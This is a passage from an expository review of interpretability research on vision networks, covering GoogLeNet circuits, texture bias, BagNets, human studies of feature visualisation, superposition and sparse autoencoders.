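A channel in mixed4c responds to cars. It takes input from a window detector, a wheel detector and a car-body detector in the layer below, with positive weights on the window detector at the top of its filter and on the wheel detector at the bottom. The arrangement of the parts therefore matters, as it does for the arch neuron.

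The next layer spreads the car feature over several channels that respond mainly to dogs, and has no channel just for cars. This makes circuits much harder to trace. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

Olah and colleagues also traced dog heads through four layers. The network has separate channels for left-facing and right-facing heads, which inhibit each other. A later channel combines the two and responds to heads facing either way, much as Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell takes input from several simple cells. When a neuron detects a head with a neck, the head excites it only if the head is on the correct side of the neck. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They also found more direct routes from these parts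 to the later head detectors, so the network does not detect dog heads only through the left and right channels.

These circuits show that GoogLeNet builds at least some complex features, including those for some objects, from simpler ones. They don't show how common this is, because Olah and colleagues chose them as illustrations. Olah and colleagues also call their general claims speculative. They found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet as well, but describe the evidence that the same circuits recur across networks as anecdotal. Circuits also seem to vary in how much they share with each other. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports that the circuits for different categories shared anywhere from less than 1 percent to more than 99 percent of their parts.

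### Networks that follow texture

A network can have a car detector built from parts and still not depend on it much to classify images. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer to make images that combine the shape of an object from one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these images from 16 categories, using only originals that all four of their networks had classified correctly.

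When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9 percent of the time. The share was 42.9 percent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16. GoogLeNet has the curve and car circuits, so these circuits do not make it classify mainly by overall shape when shape and texture conflict.

The preference for texture comes largely from the training images. Geirhos and colleagues redrew every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. They then trained a ResNet-50 on these images without changing its architecture, and its share of shape answers rose to 81 percent.

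### Classifying from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, asked how well a network can classify images without combining distant parts. They took a ResNet-50 and replaced many of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which don't enlarge the receptive field. In the resulting networks, called BagNets, the theoretical receptive field of the last convolutional layer is 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network scores each patch of that size separately for every class and averages the scores over the image, so rearranging the patches can't change the answer.

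Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested these networks on ordinary ImageNet and on the repainted version. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the percentage of images whose correct label is among the network's five highest-scoring labels.

| Network | ImageNet | Repainted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3 | 29.3 |
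| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0 | 10.0 |

Brendel and Bethge's own figures are slightly higher, at 87.6 percent for 33 pixels and 80.5 percent for 17, the latter about the same as AlexNet. A patch 33 pixels wide contains only a nearly straight piece of the curves that GoogLeNet's mixed3b channels respond to most strongly. Patches of that size are still enough to classify most ImageNet photographs, but not most of the repainted ones. The BagNets often recognised a tench by fingers against a greenish background, which is consistent with the finger and hand detectors that Hohman and colleagues found for the same fish in GoogLeNet.

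BagNets show that a network doesn't need to assemble whole objects to classify ImageNet images, but ordinary networks might do so anyway. Brendel and Bethge tested this by scrambling photographs with an algorithm that keeps local textures but destroys the overall arrangement. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 percent, while people found the scrambled images much harder to recognize.

They also masked patches of an image, first one at a time and then all together. If a network only adds up evidence from separate patches, the effect of masking them together equals the sum of the separate effects. Suppose masking a wheel lowers the score for "bicycle" by 2 and masking the saddle lowers it by 1. Masking both should then lower it by 3, and any other result means the network's response to one part depends on the other. In VGG-16, parts more than about 30 pixels apart interacted little.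 Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction, so they seem to combine parts over longer distances.

A BagNet still has many layers, so it can compose features within a patch 33 pixels wide, such as a beak or an eye from edges. But the evidence counts against the idea that convolutional networks must then assemble such parts into whole objects to classify them.

### How later networks compare

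*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) questions whether "texture" is the right name for what these networks use. It points out that the "texture" in the mixed images also contained colours and pieces of outline, and covered the background as well as the object. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have pushed them towards shape.

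Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy a network kept. They used 800 photographs, chosen mostly because a ResNet-50 classified them with confidence. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They reduced texture by smoothing surfaces while keeping edges.

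A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 percent of its accuracy when texture was removed. When the 224-pixel-wide images were cut into a grid and the pieces shuffled, it kept 83 percent with pieces about 75 pixels across, but only 28 percent with pieces about 37 pixels across. The network therefore seems to depend on structures about the size of object parts, which are too big for a 37-pixel square but mostly survive in a 75-pixel one. Shuffling the smaller pieces also adds many false edges, which may account for some of the loss. These results suggest that the network builds shapes from edges but depends much less on how the larger pieces fit together.

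Some later networks are closer to people in how much accuracy they keep after the fine shuffle. People kept 76 percent of their accuracy, a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62 percent, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65 percent. The other ResNet has the same architecture but kept only 28 percent, so the difference between the two comes from training. Some other newer networks, the EfficientNet and MobileNet variants, still depended strongly on local shape.

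Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise the shape share itself in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. A network that gets the shape right in 8 percent of images and the texture in 2 percent has the same share as one that gets 80 and 20 percent. When convolutional networks could choose any ImageNet label, they identified the shape in an average of only 4 percent of the mixed images and the texture in 21 percent. People often disagreed about the textures, with an agreement score of 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

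Kim, Lee and colleagues made new images that isolate either shape or texture, using classes that people can recognise from that cue. Convolutional networks averaged 46 percent on the shape images and 63 percent on the texture images. The two figures come from different classes, so the gap between them doesn't measure a preference for texture. But the networks can use shape when it is easy to see, so the low shape shares reported in 2018 probably understate how well they can use it.

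There is similar evidence for transformers. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) used probes to test whether a network's activations distinguish an object from its background. In several models, replacing the textures with random ones did not affect the probes' results, so the information must have come from shape. But a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it to name objects.

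### Why training might produce a hierarchy

The circuits show that a trained network can build features in stages, but not why training would lead to this. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, propose an explanation based on a simplified form of training. They assume that all the starting weights are very small, that they are much smaller in each layer than in the one before, and that the layers learn one after another. Early in training, neurons in the same layer then hardly affect one another, and each training step changes a neuron's weights w by approximately

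Δw = η(c₀u + c₁Cw).

Here η is the step size, and c₀ and c₁ are random constants that depend on the starting weights. z is the list of activations in the layer below, y is the label, and u is the average of y·z over the training examples. Each entry of u measures how well one activation predicts the label on its own. C is a table whose entry for activations i and j is the average of y·zᵢ·zⱼ, which measures how well the product of the two predicts the label.

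Each step multiplies w by C again, which strengthens some directions in w much more than others. The directions strengthened most are the eigenvectors of C whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. An eigenvector is a direction that C only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which C scales it.

In a simple example, two pixels x₁ and x₂ are each randomly +1 (bright) or −1 (dark), and the label is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ. Neither pixel predicts the label on its own, so u is zero. Their product equals the label, so C has zeros on its diagonal and ones elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the second is an edge filter. Because edges predict the label, training finds an edge detector made of two ReLU neurons with weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1), whose outputs add up to 2 if there is an edge and 0 if there is not.

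Depth matters when the label depends on more pixels. Suppose there are two such pairs, and the label is 3 if neither pair contains an edge and −1 otherwise, so that it averages zero. We can write this as

y = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄.

The first layer can find the edge filters for both pairs, because x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ each predict part of the label. The last term is a product of four pixels, but for the second layer it is a product of only two features, one from each pair. The second layer can therefore learn it the same way the first layer learned edges.

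Products of many activations are hard to learn directly because there are so many possible products. With 100 activations, there are on the order of 10,000 products of two and 100 million products of four, so a neuron with random starting weights is barely aligned with any particular product of four. According to Dandi and colleagues, each layer instead learns features that are simple combinations of activations in the layer below and that predict the label. The number of features a layer can learn depends on the amount of data, because a feature's correlation with the label must be distinguishable from correlations that arise by chance.

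This also means some tasks can't be learned in stages. If the label were just x₁x₂x₃x₄, which is +1 when the number of edges is even, every entry of C would be zero and the first layer would have nothing to strengthen. A hierarchy forms only if the intermediate features are already useful for predicting the label.

Dandi and colleagues turned the theory into an algorithm that picks the strongest eigenvectors at each layer, passes them through random weights and a nonlinear function, and repeats. They tested it by having it tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 photographs. With little data and few training steps, the algorithm made fewer errors than networks trained layer by layer with gradient descent.

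The result is encouraging, but the test used only two classes and small images. Ordinary training adjusts all layers at once, so later layers can change what earlier ones learn. Dandi and colleagues offer their simplified training as a hypothesis about real networks. Zeiler and Fergus's finding that lower layers settle first fits the theory but gives it little support, because the theory already assumes that order.

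In the theory, unlike in everyday use, a feature is simple if it is easy to compute from the layer below, whether or not it looks like part of an object. If a patch of fur already predicts "dog", a network may gain little from learning how the head joins the body. This would explain why the ResNet-50 shifted towards shape only when repainting made texture useless for predicting the label.

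## Do the pictures show what the neuron really does?

Much of the evidence for a hierarchy of features comes from people looking at pictures of neurons. In *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, Hadji and Wildes (2018) noted that studies of what happens in each layer had until then offered little other evidence. Much of the detail in pictures made by deconvolution or guided backpropagation may come from the photograph they start from. Activation maximisation usually avoids this problem by starting from noise, but it produces an extreme image unlike anything the network normally processes. A viewer might see a dog's head in that image and still be wrong about how the neuron responds to photographs of dogs.

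### Can people predict a channel's response?

If a picture shows what a channel responds to, someone who has seen it should be able to predict which new images will activate the channel. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. In each trial, a participant saw two ImageNet photographs, one that activated a given channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the strong activator. The screen also showed reference images for the channel, with strong activators on one side and weak ones on the other. In some trials these were synthetic pictures made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, and in others they were photographs. After each answer, the participant was told the correct one.

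In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly in 82 percent of trials with synthetic pictures and 92 percent with photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than chance (50 percent).

We can correct these figures for guessing. If a participant knows the answer in a fraction p of trials and guesses in the rest, the accuracy is a = p + (1 − p)/2, so p = 2a − 1. By this estimate, participants knew the answer 64 percent of the time with synthetic pictures and 84 percent of the time with photographs. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

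Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline, and the result surprised them. In a second experiment, with 23 people, the gap was wider, with 72 percent accuracy for synthetic pictures and 91 percent for photographs. When participants saw only one strongly activating image for a channel, as publications often show, their accuracy fell to 64 percent with a synthetic picture and 73 percent with a photograph.

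Participants did slightly better on hand-picked channels than on random ones, which bears on the common suspicion that researchers publish only their clearest pictures. The difference was not statistically significant, but with ten people the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Experts on convolutional networks did no better than lay people. Accuracy was reasonably high in most layers, both for channels that respond to stripes or colours and for those that respond to parts of objects. This modestly supports the layer-by-layer descriptions of GoogLeNet, because it suggests that the pictures carry real information at most depths.

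Borowski and colleagues defend using photographs as test images, though this may give reference photographs an unfair advantage, because the pictures are meant to explain how a network handles natural images. This seems correct, but the task has another weakness. A participant who sees water in all the reference photographs can pick the test photograph that contains water without knowing whether the channel responds to the water or to the fish in it.

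### Do the pictures reveal the cause?

Synthetic pictures are supposed to be especially good at separating a feature from what usually appears with it, such as a fish from the water, because the search should add only what raises the activation. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this by asking people to predict how covering a patch of an image, such as a dog's head, would change a neuron's activation. Someone who knows which feature causes the activation should know which patch matters.

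Participants were right 68 percent of the time with synthetic pictures and 60 percent of the time with no pictures. Those without pictures still scored above 50 percent, presumably because people can guess that covering the main object matters more than covering the background. The synthetic pictures helped a little, but they had no substantial advantage over simpler visualisations. This counts against the main argument for preferring synthetic pictures to top-activating examples.

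### Larger and more accurate networks

GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and a newer network might have neurons that are easier to understand. A newer network has more neurons, so each could specialise in one feature, and it may have learned from far more images. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tried the prediction task on nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Most had learned from about a million ImageNet photographs, but two had first trained on 400 million images with captions.

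The researchers picked 84 units (channels, in a convolutional network) at random from each network. Over 1,900 crowd workers gave more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks. Thirty people judged each unit. With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80 percent for all nine networks. ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, the most recent designs, scored slightly lower than GoogLeNet.

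Zimmermann and colleagues made synthetic pictures for only seven of the networks, because there was no generally accepted way to make them for the two vision transformers. In all seven, synthetic pictures were less helpful than photographs, and they tended to be less helpful the more accurately the network classified images. Part of that decline may come from the method, which was developed mainly on GoogLeNet. The team adjusted its most important settings for each network, but not every setting. Photographs don't depend on these settings, and they were also no more helpful for larger or more accurate networks.

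In most of the networks, units in late layers were about as predictable as units in early ones. The two exceptions were both networks trained on the 400 million captioned images, and their later layers were clearly easier to interpret than their early ones. A gradual change from simple to complex features therefore need not make late neurons harder to understand, at least when people judge only their strongest responses.

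In the original task, the test photographs came from the two extremes of each unit's activations. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task on two of the networks with less extreme photographs, from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile. Accuracy with photographs as references dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile and kept falling at the lower ones. Accuracy with synthetic pictures fell almost to chance when they made the task harder. The units that people understood best in the easy task were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder task.

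The harder task might be unfair if a neuron's moderate and strong activations had different causes, since the reference images show only the strong ones. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a separate peak of strong activations, which would suggest two kinds of behaviour, and did not find one. But activations with different causes can still form a single smooth distribution. GoogLeNet's curve detectors, for example, responded weakly to many images in which the person sorting them saw no curve.

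The surveys of layers are limited because crowd workers' labels and Network Dissection both describe only what a neuron responds to most strongly. A neuron labeled "dog" may respond weakly to other things most of the time, and later layers receive those weak responses too.

### Do pictures and photographs take the same route?

People's answers depend on their own perception as well as on the network. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, propose a check that needs no human judgement. A photograph of a cat activates the network's "cat" output through many neurons in earlier layers. If a synthetic picture made for the same output shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same earlier neurons. If it activates the output through different neurons, we may learn little from it about how the network recognises cats.

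Geirhos and colleagues applied the check to GoogLeNet's output classes, where they knew what each neuron should respond to. For any two images, they ranked the activations in a layer from lowest to highest and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They then compared the average correlations for three kinds of pair:

s = (r_picture − r_different)/(r_same − r_different)

Here r_picture is the correlation between photographs of a class and synthetic pictures for that class, r_same is the correlation between photographs of the same class, and r_different is that between photographs of different classes. If these were 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, s would be 0.5. A score of 1 means the synthetic picture resembles a photograph of its class as closely as another such photograph does, while a score of 0 means a synthetic cat picture is no closer to a cat photograph than a pizza photograph is.

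The similarity score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. The late rise is unsurprising because the search directly maximises an output that depends on the last layers.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. Their check does not fully support that conclusion. Photographs of the same class share backgrounds, lighting and camera angles, which make their activations more similar but may not help the network name the object. A synthetic picture without these would score below 1 even if it showed the right feature. A score near 0 in the middle layers is harder to explain this way. GoogLeNet has detectors for eyes, wheels and fur in those layers, and a good picture of a cat should activate some of the same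 detectors as photographs of cats.

The check also covered only the output neurons, which come after all the other layers. An edge or curve detector has far fewer layers before it, so there are fewer unusual ways for a picture to activate it. The result therefore casts most doubt on pictures of the most complex features.

### What a maximum can say about other inputs

A more basic problem is that the picture shows where a function has its maximum, and the function can do almost anything elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They treat a neuron as a function f that maps an image x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, to an activation between 0 and 1. They assume that visualisation works perfectly, so the user knows which images give the highest and lowest activations and what those activations are. The user then has to predict f(x) for some other image.

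A user who knows nothing else can always answer with the midpoint,

m = (f_max + f_min)/2,

and will never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem says that no way of interpreting the two pictures can guarantee anything better. For every neuron and every rule for making predictions, there is another possible neuron with the same two pictures and the same extreme activations, for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image. A second theorem shows that the pictures can't even guarantee a correct answer to whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

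These results hold for neural networks in general, including trained ones. They also hold for much simpler functions. Take two neurons with two pixels each:

f₁ = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and f₂ = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂.

The functions f₁ and f₂ each have a maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and a minimum of 0 when both are black, so their pictures are identical. But if only the first pixel is white, f₁ is 0.9 and f₂ is 0.1.

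The problem in this example comes from limiting each pixel separately. If we instead limited the overall length of the input, as in the earlier examples with edges, each neuron's best input would be proportional to its weights, and we could tell the neurons apart. This fails with more layers, because a neuron that takes the larger of two edge responses can have the same picture as a neuron that responds to only one of the edges.

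If a neuron's activation changes only slowly from one image to the next, and the user knows how slowly, the pictures can show which extreme a new image is closer to. They allow exact predictions of the activation only in trivial cases, such as when it is a straight-line function of a single pixel.

The theorem rules out any guarantee that the pictures are reliable, but it doesn't show how often they mislead in networks that people train. Borowski's participants predicted GoogLeNet's responses well above chance, which would be surprising if its neurons behaved as erratically as the theorem permits. But those were responses to extreme photographs. Results on harder photographs were near chance, as we would expect if knowing a function's maximum reveals little about the rest of it. Someone with access to a network can also alter it so that its pictures mislead while its behaviour on photographs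 hardly changes.

### Recovering a known answer

Another way to test a method is to use it where we already know roughly what it should find, such as in the visual cortex, which neuroscientists have studied for decades. The first visual area, V1, responds to small edges at particular orientations. V2 and V3 have larger receptive fields and respond to contours and textures, and V4 responds to curves and fragments of shapes. Further on, the fusiform face area responds more to faces than to other objects.

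Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, looked for this progression in a brain encoder, a network that predicts brain activity from what a person sees. TRIBE v2 uses the activations of V-JEPA 2, a transformer trained on video, to predict brain-scan signals at about 20,000 points on the cortex. Its training did not specify which regions should prefer edges or faces.

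For each of seven regions, Bladon and Bent searched for a greyscale image that maximised

A(region) − A(rest) − λ‖S‖².

A(region) is the average predicted activity in the target region, and A(rest) is the average in the rest of the cortex. Subtracting A(rest) discourages images that excite the whole cortex. S holds the strengths of the waves that make up the image, so the last term limits fine texture. The optimization ran for 3,000 steps from each of five random starts, with the same settings for every region.

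The images for V1 were dense fields of small edges. Those for V2 looked similar but had slightly more junctions, and the patterns for V3 were noticeably larger. The images for V4 had curves two to three times as large as the patterns for V1. All five images for the face area had facial features such as eyes, noses or mouths. The search used no generator trained on photographs, so the faces can't have come from such a generator.

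The progression is less clear in the numbers. The table gives every area's predicted response to the best image made for each area.

| Image made for | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.155 | 0.123 | 0.086 | 0.087 |
| V2 | 0.158 | 0.138 | 0.119 | 0.126 |
| V3 | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.179 | 0.251 |
| V4 | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.128 | 0.292 |

The image made for V2 excites V1 more than V2, and the image made for V3 excites V4 more than V3. But some areas may have larger predicted responses than others, so it is fairer to compare each area's responses to the different images, within a column. V2, V3 and V4 each respond most to their own image. V1 responds very slightly more to V2's image than to its own, which is possible because the search also penalised activity in other areas. The images are therefore specific to their areas, though only weakly for V1 and V2.

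The face images drove the predicted face area to 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face and 0.039 for a line drawing. Bladon and Bent used only one photograph and one drawing, so the ratio of about four to one is rough, but the search still found something the encoder responds to far more strongly than to a real face. A colour version scored slightly higher, at 0.343, helped by a pink and teal texture laid over the face. The image with the highest activation was not always the most face-like.

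The pictures showed the right category but also included unrelated material. This suggests they are more useful for studying broad trends, such as whether features grow larger and more complex, than for identifying the exact pattern a neuron prefers.

Several things weaken the test. Bladon and Bent judged the progression by eye, knowing which area each image belonged to, and ran no significance tests. Having viewers sort unlabelled images by area would give stronger evidence. Bladon and Bent also replaced one face image in the published grid with the clearest face they had produced. The images for an area that responds to places partly failed, showing straight lines but no recognisable scenes. Each target was also an average over dozens or hundreds of points on the cortex, which may well be easier to interpret than a single artificial neuron.

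### Why activation maps are weaker evidence

Many papers support the standard answer with activation maps, a different kind of picture. An activation map shows one channel's activations at every position for one image, usually as a coloured grid. It shows where in that image the channel responded, but not which pattern activates the channel most strongly or which pixels made a particular neuron respond.

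One channel might respond to brown, another to any dark blob, and a third only to the spots of a particular disease. In a photograph of a green leaf with one brown spot caused by that disease, all three activation maps would be bright at the spot and dark elsewhere. A researcher would need other images to tell the channels apart, such as brown soil, a dark hole in a leaf and a spot caused by another disease.

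In *A Compact and Efficient 1.251 Million Parameter Machine Learning CNN Model PD36-C*, Sherifi, Rustemi and colleagues (2026) examined a network that identifies plant diseases from photographs of leaves. They ran one test image through it and displayed the first 16 channels of each of its eight convolutional layers. They describe edge and colour detectors in the first two layers, detectors for textures and the boundaries of damaged areas in the next two, and activations specific to diseased regions in the last four. They take this as qualitative evidence of a meaningful hierarchy.

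These maps can't establish that the network has such a hierarchy, though it may well have one. Pooling shrinks the maps from 224 positions across in the first two layers to 28 in the last two, so the later maps would look coarser and less like the leaf whatever their channels responded to. The display includes half the channels in the first layer but only one in sixteen in the last. The maps also come from a single diseased leaf, with no healthy leaf for comparison, so they can't show that a channel is specific to disease.

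Sherifi, Halili and Kasa-Halili (2026), in *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification*, present the same kind of display for a network that classifies eye scans. They conclude more carefully that the maps are "consistent with progressively more abstract feature representations". That is fair, but the maps are also consistent with channels that respond to brightness or contrast at larger and larger scales.

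Activation maps are much more informative when researchers compare them with labels across many images, as in Network Dissection. A channel that responds to brown and a channel that responds to one disease would then get different scores.

### Pictures as hypotheses

Defenders of feature visualisation can reply that they always meant the pictures to be used with other evidence. *Feature Visualization* says that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and its appendix shows dataset examples beside the synthetic pictures. On this view, a picture suggests what a neuron might respond to, and other methods test the suggestion. Geirhos and colleagues largely agree, recommending the pictures for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it, and advising that they be combined with other methods.

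Researchers later checked the pictures of GoogLeNet's curve detectors by testing the neurons on drawn curves and reading their weights. If the pictures had been misleading, these checks would probably have exposed the mistake.

The reply is a less convincing reason to prefer synthetic pictures to photographs, because a good source of hypotheses should lead people to the right guess, and photographs did this better in the prediction experiments. Synthetic pictures are still useful, especially alongside photographs, because they can suggest something that the dataset doesn't contain or raise doubts about a feature that always appears together with another.

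The reply also doesn't help when nobody runs the tests. Olah and colleagues labeled some of GoogLeNet's early channels after spending only a few minutes on each, so those labels are still hypotheses.

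## Is a feature kept in a single neuron?

Some neurons respond to several unrelated patterns, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The red and green peppers that activate a "bell pepper" neuron are related, but channel 55 in GoogLeNet's mixed4e block responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues argue that no subtle property shared by cats and cars explains this, because the channel's feature visualisations show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

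GoogLeNet has a separate channel for cars in mixed4c, and the next layer mixes cars with dogs, so the mixing isn't due to a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues believe that it saves neurons for more important tasks. If cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer can still distinguish them.

### More features than neurons

If every feature had its own neuron, a layer with n neurons could hold at most n features. With more features than neurons, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, some neurons must respond to several of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use the term superposition for a layer that represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature has a direction instead of a neuron, and the layer's activations are a sum:

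h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i in the input and wᵢ is its direction, a vector of n numbers with length 1. A later neuron can read feature i by using wᵢ as its weights to compute h·wᵢ. At most n directions can be at right angles to one another, so with more than n features, some directions overlap. The reading for one feature then includes a little of the others, which is called interference.

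Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B, without ReLU, and has to hold three features. The best arrangement places their directions 120 degrees apart, for example

w₁ = (0.71, 0.71), w₂ = (−0.97, 0.26), w₃ = (0.26, −0.97).

The overlap between any two directions is the cosine of 120 degrees, or −½. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU then sets the negative readings to zero, leaving the correct values of 1, 0 and 0.

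| Features present | Neuron A | Neuron B | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.97 | 0.26 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0.26 | −0.97 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.26 | 0.97 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features occur together, the readings identify them but halve their strength. When all three occur, the layer's activations are the same as when none do, so later layers can't distinguish the two cases. These errors matter little if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each feature appears independently in 1 percent of images, two or more appear together in about 0.03 percent of images, compared with 50 percent if each appears in half of them.

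Elhage and colleagues found that training produces such arrangements in small networks. They trained a model to store five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the model stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon. They caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

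Larger layers can hold many more features with less interference. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a lower limit on the largest overlap between any two of d directions in n dimensions:

√((d − n)/(n(d − 1)))

For three features and two neurons, the formula gives ½, so no arrangement can have less overlap than directions 120 degrees apart. For 1,000 features and 100 neurons, it gives only about 0.095. The formula doesn't guarantee that an arrangement this good exists, but the number of directions whose overlaps can all stay within any fixed limit grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

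### What this does to pictures of neurons

The toy layer shows how single-neuron pictures can miss features. Suppose each image in a dataset contains just one of the three features. Feature 1 then activates both neurons most strongly, so the top-activating examples for A and B all show feature 1. Features 2 and 3 appear only in examples that activate the neurons less.

Activation maximisation can combine features in one image. Its picture for A would mix features 1 and 3, which together raise A's activation from 0.71 to 0.97. Its picture for B would mix features 1 and 2. Neither method shows feature 2 or 3 on its own, although the layer represents all three equally well. Some of the channels that raters could not interpret in the AlexNet trained on Places may hold features in this way.

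A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that a layer uses superposition. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two neurons store two features whose directions are at right angles to each other but 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't overlap, so a later layer can read each one exactly. According to Elhage and colleagues, ReLU makes features more likely to line up with neurons because it acts on each neuron separately, but it doesn't guarantee it.

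*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* draws the same distinction. It also cites a 2013 study by Szegedy and colleagues, who found single neurons in vision models no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. Researchers need a way to find the directions that correspond to features, whatever the reason for the mixing.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of one layer, while the original network stays unchanged. In the basic form described in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), it has an encoder and a decoder:

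z = ReLU(E(v − b)) and v̂ = Dz + b.

Here v is the layer's list of activations. The encoder's weights E turn it into a longer list z, with one number for each item in a dictionary. The decoder's weights D contain a direction for each item, and it adds these directions in the amounts given by z to produce v̂, a reconstruction of v. The constants b shift the zero point. Training minimises

‖v − v̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …).

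The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty, which favours using few items at low strengths. The penalty is necessary because a dictionary with more items than neurons can reconstruct the same activations in many ways. In the toy layer, w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0, so the item strengths (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) give the same reconstruction. The penalty is λ for the first set and 4λ for the second, so the first is selected, which is the correct answer. Instead of using a penalty, other versions keep only a fixed number of the strongest items.

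The idea comes from vision research. Olshausen and Field (1996) looked for a sparse code for natural images and found small oriented patterns like the receptive fields in the primary visual cortex.

An item in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary has a single activation for any input, just like a neuron, so researchers can visualise it with the same tools. They can collect its top-activating examples, use gradient ascent through the encoder and the original network to compute an image that activates it, or measure its effective receptive field. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) measured the effective receptive field of an item in a vision transformer that seemed to represent despair. The item was most active at a patch of background floor, but tracing the activation back to the pixels led to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, which a crop around that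 patch would have left out.

### The missing curve detectors

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the activations that ImageNet photographs produced in GoogLeNet's first five layers. She then tested the autoencoders' features on the kind of drawn curves that others had used to test the network's ten known curve channels. Some features closely matched those channels, and others responded to orientations in the gaps between them.

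Gorton also looked at channels that Olah and colleagues had found hard to describe. One channel in conv2d1 separated into items for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast and complex edge patterns. A mixed3b channel that responded to curves in two very different orientations separated mainly into three items, one for each orientation and one for both. When Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, the highest activation fell for the double-curve item and rose for the two single-curve items. This suggests that the double-curve item was a flaw in the dictionary, not a real feature.

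Gorton sampled images from ten levels of each item's activation to avoid relying on extreme cases. But she presents the results as examples from an early study and doesn't try to show how common they are. In mixed3a and mixed3b, she at first trained on only one of the layer's parallel branches. She later found that many features in mixed3b seem to spread across branches, so the original dictionaries probably missed some. The items shown from these early layers are still fairly simple, such as gradients, boundaries and curves, so they don't contradict the order researchers found with single channels.

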